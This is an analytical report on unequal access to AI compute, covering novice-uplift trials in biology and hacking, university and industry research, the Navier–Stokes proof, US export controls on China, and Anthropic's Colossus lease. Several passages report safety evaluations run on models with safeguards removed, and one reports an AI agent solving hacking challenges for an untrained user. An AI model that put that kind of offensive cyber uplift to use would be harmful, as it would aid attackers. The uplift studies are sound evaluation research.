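The fear that wide access will let small groups cause mass harm depends partly on how much AI helps people without training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched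 off. The rest had only the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Nine successes were too few to measure AI's effect precisely. The confidence interval includes success rates from one-quarter to 2.6 times the rate without AI.

Other results hint at a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it got that far. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

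In the one task that enough people completed for a comparison, heavy users of the AI models were not significantly more likely to succeed either. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Results like these can go out of date quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) describe a trial by the research organisation RAND in which chatbots from August 2025 gave people no statistically significant help with hacking challenges. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and an AI assistant. The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person running it needed no knowledge of cybersecurity.

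Biology may not change so abruptly. An agent can carry out a cyberattack itself, but in the trial by Hong and colleagues people still had to do the laboratory work. Better models could remove some of the other obstacles, since the 2025 models often gave wrong technical answers and participants struggled to get useful ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. It also measured only how likely a person is to succeed, but the argument that many actors mean more danger depends on how many people would try.

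### From the laboratory to society

Experiments hold most conditions fixed. In Project Deal, for example, nobody could switch to a better agent after a bad bargain. In a real market, people might learn which agents bargain well, which would shrink the advantage of having a better one, or firms might design offers that exploit weak agents, which would increase it. A week of trading among 69 colleagues gives little idea which effect would be larger.

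The experiments also use tiny amounts of compute compared with what the largest holders have. OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing in 2025 would pay for about 97 million runs of AISI's hardest test, at $168 each. AISI's published results mostly stop at around 100 million tokens per attempt, so they provide little evidence of what anyone could achieve with millions of attempts at once.

Few of these researchers varied compute. Jones, Neumann and Gros, and AISI did, but they studied programs, not people or institutions. Anthropic varied the model, but Opus and Haiku differ in more than compute. The trials in schools and laboratories compared people who had AI with people who didn't, so they cannot show what happens when everyone has AI and some have a thousand times more compute than others.

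Better experiments are possible. Anthropic could repeat its market with the same model for everyone and randomly vary how many tokens each agent may use. A public body that receives more good research proposals than its chips can support could award some of its compute by lottery, then compare what the winners and losers produce over the following years.

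## Observational studies of universities and scientists with little compute

University scientists still write most papers about large AI models, but companies build most of the models. Several research groups have compared universities with companies to find out how much of this difference comes from computing power. A shortage of compute can keep scientists from contributing to their field. It can also leave no independent researchers able to check the largest models, and this second harm may need a different remedy.

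### Who publishes papers and who builds models

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Their method relies on the result of the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, which a neural network trained on graphics chips won by a margin that few experts had expected. AI research soon needed far more computing power, while other parts of computer science changed much less. Ahmed and Wahed used 47 conferences from those other areas to estimate how many papers each group would have published at the ten AI conferences without that unexpected result.

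Large technology companies published 44 more papers per AI conference each year than this estimate, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301st to 500th published five fewer. The 2012 result raised the value of chips, data and skilled people, so these numbers measure the effect of the new methods as a whole.

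In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) identified which of 650 notable models were in the top quarter for training compute among models of the same period. Universities made about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s but only about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams with only industry researchers made about 81 percent.

One set of figures ends in 2019 and the other in 2022. The gap in model building has probably widened since then, because frontier models' training compute has kept growing rapidly.

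More recent counts of papers look better for universities. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 about foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The senior author worked at a university in 4,851 cases and at a company in 1,425. Accepted papers used a median of four graphics chips.

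Four chips can be enough because most of these scientists study or adapt a model that someone else trained. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most popular choice, and only 13 percent of the papers dealt with pre-training, the expensive main phase of training. But the true median may be higher than four, because few papers state how many chips their authors used. Hao and colleagues also surveyed authors, and among those whose answers they could compare with the paper, 46 percent had used more chips than the paper stated.

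### Chips and citations

The newest data come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13,921 papers from three leading language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median computing speed rose from 91 to 1,248 trillion operations per second. The higher figure equals about four Nvidia A100 chips.

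Each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most computing speed accounted for 84 to 90 percent of all reported speed but only 27 to 32 percent of citations. If citations were unrelated to computing speed, these papers would have received about 20 percent. After accounting for topic, year, conference and team size, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much computing speed was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations (95 percent interval 1.3 to 5.8). With another common citation measure, the rise was only 1.3 points, and the interval included zero.

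This relationship is weak, but the data cover only existing papers, so they miss projects that scientists dropped for lack of chips. The comparison is also mostly between small numbers of chips, since only 12 percent of the 2025 papers that stated a number used nine or more. It therefore gives little idea of what a laboratory with hundreds of thousands of chips can do that a university cannot.

Chen and colleagues also point out that some authors own no chips and pay to use a company's model over the internet. These authors' work can depend on a lot of computing power that their papers never mention.

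### Pay, data, engineers and choice of topic

Companies attract scientists with money as well as chips. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 professors whom large companies hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and press reports of salaries in the millions. Because a scientist may leave for both, the effect of pay is hard to separate from that of compute. Companies also have private user data, which a university could not replace by buying more chips.

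Large clusters also need specialist engineers to divide work among thousands of chips and handle the chips that fail during long training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues note that doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, without such engineers. A university that suddenly received 10,000 chips might therefore struggle to use them well.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the share of papers from university-only teams fell in branches of AI where abstracts mentioned compute-related words more often. Universities may have been unable to afford the computing, or some of their scientists may have preferred questions that need less of it.

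Some evidence from China suggests that money for compute matters. Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models trained outside industry, and government-sponsored laboratories there gave their scientists unusually generous funding and computing power. But the funding could also pay for engineers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of chips. Reputation seems to explain only a little of the citation advantage. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the past citation records of authors and institutions in a smaller sample, the estimated advantage fell from 3.1 to 2.7 percentile points.

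### Who can check the largest models

Nobody has a good measure of independent scrutiny, so there is less evidence about it than about publishing. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at whether researchers released their code, which helps others repeat the work. In a sample of 94 papers presenting new models, they estimated that university-only teams released code 81 percent of the time and industry-only teams about 49 percent. They describe the industry teams as "about 32% less likely" to release code, but the difference is 32 percentage points. The sample is so small that the industry figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 80 percent.

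Code is also only part of what a critic needs. The table compares three ways of helping a university that has little compute.

| What the university gets | What its scientists can contribute | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | New uses for the model, and studies of how it works inside | That model, but not closed ones |
| Paid access to a closed model | Research that uses the model as a tool | The model's answers, within the provider's terms |
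| More chips of its own | New models, up to the size the chips allow | Published methods and open models, at a larger scale |

All three help scientists contribute, and open-weight models have clearly done so already. They help much less with scrutinizing the strongest models. A paying customer can't inspect a closed model's parameters, and a company may change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats a test. Marciniak adds that a provider's terms of service can define what research is permitted, and that a university relying on free cloud credits may shift towards topics that suit the company's platform.

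Permission to use a model in the way a study requires can be harder to get than chips. AISI's cyber-range tests were cheap, for example, but they needed models without their usual safeguards. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend third-party audits and "structured access", in which a company gives outside researchers controlled use of a model. Either could improve scrutiny without giving universities large data centres. But unless a law requires them, the company being checked decides who gets access and what they may see.

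### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics is a useful case because pure mathematicians need no private data and, until recently, needed little computing power. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow under these equations can break down so that its speed grows without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can.

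About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and generated roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* estimates that the computing cost millions of dollars.

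At the capacity of 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for autumn 2025, OpenAI could generate 130 billion tokens in about ten minutes. The job probably took more computing than this suggests, because a stronger model may need more computing per token and the agents also had to read each other's messages. Even so, it was a minor expense for OpenAI, while the same amount of money would take up a large university grant.

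Smaller efforts can also produce important results. OpenAI had earlier used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. If the larger run cost $3 million and cost rises in proportion to agent-hours, the smaller one cost about $17,000, which many mathematics departments could afford. But they could not have bought either run, because OpenAI had not released the model.

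The work relied on people as well as compute. Metz reported in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* that OpenAI's researchers carried key ideas from one team of agents to another.

### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had been using AI on closely related problems. After hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI began its effort on 1 September and had a checked proof by 6 September. Buckmaster says OpenAI then offered to let him write the paper on the full result if he credited its model, but without Alpöge as a co-author. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's unpublished work.

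Whoever deserves the credit, the speed matters for anyone with less compute. A mathematician who was months ahead used to have time to finish after word got out, but a company can now hear a rumour and have a proof within five days. Understanding AI argues that if everyone acted on rumours this way, mathematicians would have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish.

Buckmaster had wanted to make a more hopeful point, that one mathematician with a language model could now do all this work in a month. In November, he and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down even without the outside force used in OpenAI's proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, described the new result that month. A small team can therefore still lead, but this pair includes an employee of a frontier developer, so it is hardly typical of mathematicians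 with little compute.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also unusually easy to check. Anyone can run the Lean version without repeating the search that found it, so unequal compute did not prevent outsiders from scrutinizing this result. The model is harder to scrutinize. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's tools in his research, and the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Outsiders cannot test that statement without access to OpenAI's records.

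### A survey of early-career mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October. Respondents with different opinions of AI agreed most on three concerns: unequal access to compute, strain on peer review, and effects beyond mathematics.

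Of the 181 respondents who answered a question about how they paid for AI subscriptions, 62 percent paid at least part of the cost themselves. Another 23 percent had access through their department or university, 20 percent through an adviser or research group, and 12 percent free from an AI laboratory. Respondents could choose more than one answer. One feared that hiring would become a struggle between people who can afford the most powerful models and people who can't. Another worried that a university might buy a professor $2,000 worth of tokens instead of paying a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year.

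About 70 percent of respondents said they had become less likely over the previous couple of months to stay in academic mathematics. Unequal compute can explain only part of this. Many worried that AI would solve their research problems before they did or make their skills less valuable, which could happen even if every mathematician had the same amount of compute.

The survey spread through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. Brandenberger and colleagues do not present the survey as rigorous data collection. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 more AI-generated mathematics papers.

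### What everyone gains from published results

Anyone who can understand a published proof can use it, however much it cost to find. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that had been open since 1946. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture. A mathematics professor in Pune told The Indian Express, in *‘Like a conversation with a fellow mathematician over coffee’*, that the October papers, three of which OpenAI later withdrew, helped some Indian students learn about open problems.

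King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points to a larger example from biology, a public database of more than 200 million protein structures predicted by AlphaFold. A laboratory can look up a structure there without computing it. King also warns that AI systems able to do whole research projects could concentrate scientific power.

Paid access adds to these benefits. In a post quoted by The Decoder, a professor in London said that a day with GPT-5.5 Pro had covered routine work that would once have taken weeks. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, describes using AI to prove new theorems and put them into a form that computers can check. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, and many were optimistic about their own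 work, at least for the near future.

A public result can still teach people little. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians told NPR that they had so far found it very hard to learn anything from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript. Academics will probably do much of the work needed to turn such proofs into ideas that others can use. If fewer young people stay in the field, fewer people will be able to do that work.

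A correct published result is equally useful to a patient or an engineer whether a university or a company found it, so the gains from AlphaFold's database easily outweigh some scientists' loss of standing. Scientists' loss of independence is more serious than their loss of standing, because companies choose which results to publish and outsiders need enough expertise and access to question them. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged a combined $15 million to a fund for mathematicians, according to VietNamNet's *76% nhà toán học trẻ tính đường bỏ nghề*. At $40,000 a year, that would pay for 375 years of postdoctoral work, but it would also make more mathematicians financially dependent on companies whose claims they may need to check.

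## What export controls on China show about a shortage of compute

American export controls on China are closer to an experiment with scarce compute than comparisons between universities and companies are. China has millions of science and engineering graduates, spare electricity and rich technology companies, but since 2022 the United States has cut off part of its supply of AI chips. China's best models have stayed roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, but its developers have had more trouble running them for large numbers of customers.

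### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia responded with weaker chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800 and later the H20. In October 2023, BIS also banned shipments to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. That rule did not expressly mention renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that the rules prevented it from buying.

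In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing requirements. It would also have controlled exports of some models' parameters. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The United States also changed its policy on the weaker chips, stopping sales of the H20 in spring 2025 and allowing them again that summer. From January 2026 it considered licences for the stronger H200. According to ServerNews, exporters had to show that American buyers would not lose out, and Chinese buyers had to adopt compliance procedures and make the chips available for testing in the United States. Nvidia received licences but had shipped no H200s to China by the end of January, according to Epoch AI.

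The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already do so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States. It also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

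### How much compute China has

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese customers have legally bought Nvidia chips with the computing power of about 400,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) since 2022. Smugglers brought in another 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e in 2024 and 2025, so China may have received more Nvidia computing power illegally than legally. Epoch AI's main estimate is that Chinese companies held about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, just over 5 percent of the world's stock, not counting smuggled or rented chips. Legally bought Nvidia chips account for about 400,000 of that, and most of the remaining 600,000 or so comes from Huawei.

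| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100e) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought officially | about 400,000 | 2022 to 2025 |
| Nvidia chips smuggled in | 300,000 to 1.6 million | 2024 and 2025 |
| Huawei and other chips | roughly 600,000 | end of 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 to 1.2 million | 2026 |

In April 2026, ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chips from every source and reached about 2.8 million H100e. A companion piece started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and reached nearly the same number, although the two writers had not compared results.

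The agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The second calculation found that the known work would need a minimum of about 558,000 H100e, then assumed that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The writer considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million H100e for 2026, according to ServerNews. That would be about 9 percent of the world's stock if global growth continued at its recent rate. IFP projected 8.8 million for 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad, but it made this projection before the November rule.

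Chinese factories cannot yet make up for the shortage. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 chip output to have less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, mainly because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The Center for a New American Security estimates that only 26 percent of the chips China's main foundry makes are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC, as Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Huawei has still built some large sites. The one at Horinger holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, but they match only about 81,000 H100s, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

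### How far behind the models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The comparison is a rough guide to China's position, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

Sebastian Raschka, a language-model engineer, measures how far each open-weight model lags behind closed ones by counting the days between it and the first closed model that scored at least as well on a fixed set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. It was 64 days behind at its release, compared with 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, at its own release.

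Amazon owned about 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice the official holdings of all Chinese companies combined, so a national shortage of chips cannot explain its longer lag. Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its compute, or Moonshot may have better methods.

Other measurements give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on cybersecurity tests for Epoch AI in October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a somewhat smaller gap in July, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two used different tests and models, so they do not show that the gap grew after July. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, estimated the lag using the research nonprofit METR's measurements of how long a task each model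 can complete. Tom's Hardware reports the estimate in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

| Comparison with the best closed models | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
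| Open-weight models, cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can prepare for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

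Epoch AI has also compared Chinese models directly with American ones and found an average lag of seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the true lag is about two months longer, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

### Why months, scores and customers point different ways

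A lag measured in months grows even when neither side releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 to 93 days because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. The lag therefore looks smaller when measured just after a big Chinese release than just before one.

The size of the capability gap also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, or 2 points a month. If the leaders sped up to 3 points a month, the same lag would mean a gap of 12 points.

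The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the choice of tests. On Raschka's fixed index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 8 percent lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (337 to 368). On the current version of Artificial Analysis's index, it scored 28 percent lower (47 to 65), according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The newer version includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model makes up facts.

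Fogelson and colleagues describe evidence that general capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so a large shortage of compute produces a fairly small lag. IFP estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese developers, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad. If both sides use equally good methods and increase their effective compute 14-fold a year, as the leading developer does in Gundlach and colleagues' example, the lag is ln(16) ÷ ln(14) ≈ 1.05 years, or 12.6 months. IFP used past trends to estimate a lag of about 13 months. Neither months of lag nor scores measure how many people a developer can serve.

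| American compute relative to Chinese | Lag in capability | Copies the Chinese developer can run for each American copy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6.3 months | 1 in 4 |
| 16 times | 12.6 months | 1 in 16 |
| 64 times | 18.9 months | 1 in 64 |

The last column assumes that both developers run models of the same size on the same share of their chips. Each fourfold increase in the shortage adds about six months to the lag and cuts the number of copies a developer can run to a quarter. A developer can therefore be only a year behind in model quality but do a sixteenth as much work with its models.

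### Two readings of the same gap

These figures could be read as evidence that the controls failed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, days after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. Early assessments put the model level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, though behind the best American models. Moonshot had only about 300 employees. According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that a shortage of compute had forced the company to invent more efficient methods.

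Kimi K3 may have been less of a departure from earlier Chinese models than it seemed. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it four to six months behind and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's capability index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Its size, 2.8 trillion parameters, also makes it expensive to run.

A shortage of compute may instead mostly limit how many copies of a model a developer can run, how many experiments its researchers can try and how many customers it can serve. Somaia's argument is compatible with this reading, since she added that a small laboratory might be able to make a frontier model but not afford to serve it. We would expect Chinese models to score well on tests under either reading, so choosing between the two readings requires other evidence.

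### Queues, prices and delayed releases

Chinese developers have repeatedly run short of capacity after a successful launch. Users of Kimi K2 complained in July 2025 that it was slow, and its developer, Moonshot, publicly acknowledged the problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model that summer to avoid similar trouble. A year later, Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers, as Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports. Sudden popularity could overload any company, so these episodes are only moderate evidence of a national shortage.

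The companies' attempts to obtain chips are better evidence. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba asked BIS for permission to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide about as much compute as all Chinese companies together were renting abroad, according to ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Companies would be unlikely to seek so many expensive chips if better methods had made them unnecessary.

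Prices are harder to interpret. Kimi K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. Earlier Chinese open-weight models were much cheaper than American ones. Scarce chips could have raised Kimi K3's cost, but so could its size and the many tokens it used.

China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice that many a week. Scarce compute may be one cause of these gaps, but companies that give their models away would probably earn less anyway.

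Usage figures, such as token counts, measure demand for Chinese models rather than their developers' computing power, so they can make the shortage look smaller than it is. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. Anyone with enough chips can host such a model, so a popular Chinese model may be running on American chips in America. Mint suggests that Chinese developers publish their models partly so that other companies can serve the customers they cannot.

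There is less evidence about research, because developers rarely disclose how many experiments they run. The closest evidence is a set of internal forecasts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and a person who knows its operations said it expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. Chinese data centres could not make up the difference. This forecast comes from an anonymous source and describes a complete loss that has not happened, but it suggests that the company saw rented chips as essential to its pace.

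### Copying, leaks, stockpiles and spending

The controls are a flawed experiment because several other things affected Chinese progress at the same time.

**Imitation.** Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its models that it linked to suspected distillation and attributed to Chinese companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. IFP estimates that Chinese developers would lag by 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts about 6.5 months from that lag. A lag of about six months could therefore result from a 16-fold compute shortage with a lot of distillation or a fourfold shortage with none.

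ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is larger, because a follower can also wait for training data to get cheaper or adopt methods that American developers have already shown to work. Chinese inventions also help American developers, though less so in ChinaTalk's view.

The controls never cut China off from advanced chips completely, because some were still smuggled or rented. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. They could only have rented or smuggled these chips. Since some of China's best developers apparently had advanced chips, close competition from Chinese models is weak evidence that a developer can manage without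 them.

The full effect of a ban may appear only after stocks obtained beforehand run out. Chinese customers bought perhaps 10 to 20 percent of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first controls. In April 2026, much of Huawei's production still relied on TSMC parts it had obtained before the controls tightened, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*.

Export controls gave China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. Huawei now plans to release its Ascend 960DT training chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than scheduled. Beijing has also told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, according to Reuters' sources, so part of the current shortage results from China's own policy.

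China might have had less compute even without controls. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese technology companies. That is a 7.5-fold difference in spending, compared with a 16-fold difference in compute between the top developers. The two comparisons cover different companies, and Chinese companies may have spent less because they could not buy the chips they wanted. Still, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole 16-fold gap to the controls.

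### The November 2026 rule as a second test

These causes may be easier to separate using the restriction on renting than the earlier controls, because the restriction has a clear starting date and affects some companies more than others. It changes who may use existing chips without reducing their number. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in Asia already have spare capacity as a result.

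ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters provide about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for training the most advanced models. By the end of 2028, every 10 percent of rented compute that the rule actually stops would delay China in reaching a given level of such compute by a little over a month. Stopping half would delay it by five or six months. The delay in models would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers could still copy stronger models and improve their methods.

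The effect of the controls depends heavily on enforcement. The largest landlord to Chinese companies in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company. That company is probably ByteDance, which might claim the exemption for recommendation systems. BIS may also grant licences freely, and Chinese companies could rent through intermediaries. Moonshot has already stepped up its efforts to rent chips in Europe.

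Early delays do not yet show how much the loss of rented chips is slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better American defences against distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models now fall further behind, the loss of rented chips, the loss of answers to copy, or both could be responsible.

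Comparing Chinese developers would help identify the cause of any slowdown. Moonshot trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers, while DeepSeek is moving its work to Huawei chips. Defences against distillation affect both. If Moonshot's next flagship slips to mid-2027, as one insider expects, while DeepSeek keeps to its usual pace, the loss of rented compute would be the more likely cause. If both slow down equally, the defences against distillation or a shortage common to all Chinese developers would be a more plausible cause.

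## Case reports: access refused, rationed, rented from rivals and publicly provided

Export controls affect whole countries, but in 2026 individual companies and agencies also found that they relied on computing power or models that others controlled. Anthropic ran short of chips and rented them from a competitor, and several developers offered their strongest models only to users they selected. These cases give little idea of how common such dependence is, because journalists rarely write about customers whose service is uninterrupted.

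### Anthropic's lease of a competitor's data centre

In early 2026 Anthropic had more customers than its chips could serve. The company had planned for roughly tenfold growth that year, but chief executive Dario Amodei said it was on course to grow 80-fold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic rationed access even for paying subscribers, who ran into message caps, slower service at peak hours and time limits on the Claude Code agent, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* describes.

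In May, Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre where SpaceX had run Grok, a competitor to Anthropic's Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that the site has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The deal, which also covered part of Colossus 2, cost up to $15 billion a year.

With the added compute, Anthropic promised to double the usage limits on Claude Code and stopped slowing down two of its subscription plans at peak times. It also raised the limits for developers who pay by the token. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*, developers in the lowest tier could now generate 80,000 tokens a minute instead of 8,000, and those in the highest tier 800,000 instead of 400,000. The highest limit was now ten times the lowest, down from 50 times.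 The added compute therefore made access more equal among Anthropic's users, though the company could have divided it differently.

SpaceX had several reasons to rent chips to Anthropic, a competitor that SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, had called "evil" earlier in the year. Bloomberg found that SpaceX had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres (reported in Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, 2026). Mixing chip types makes it harder to train one large model but matters less for running finished ones. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a large tenant made its finances look better.

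The lease is good evidence that chips go to whoever values them most, even when the owner and the renter compete. But SpaceX was giving up a site it had trouble using. An owner whose own models needed the chips might have refused.

### Who gained leverage

Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company could end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies later told investors and regulators. SpaceX's final prospectus added that neither company could give notice in the first three months. Musk wrote that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips or use them for its own models.

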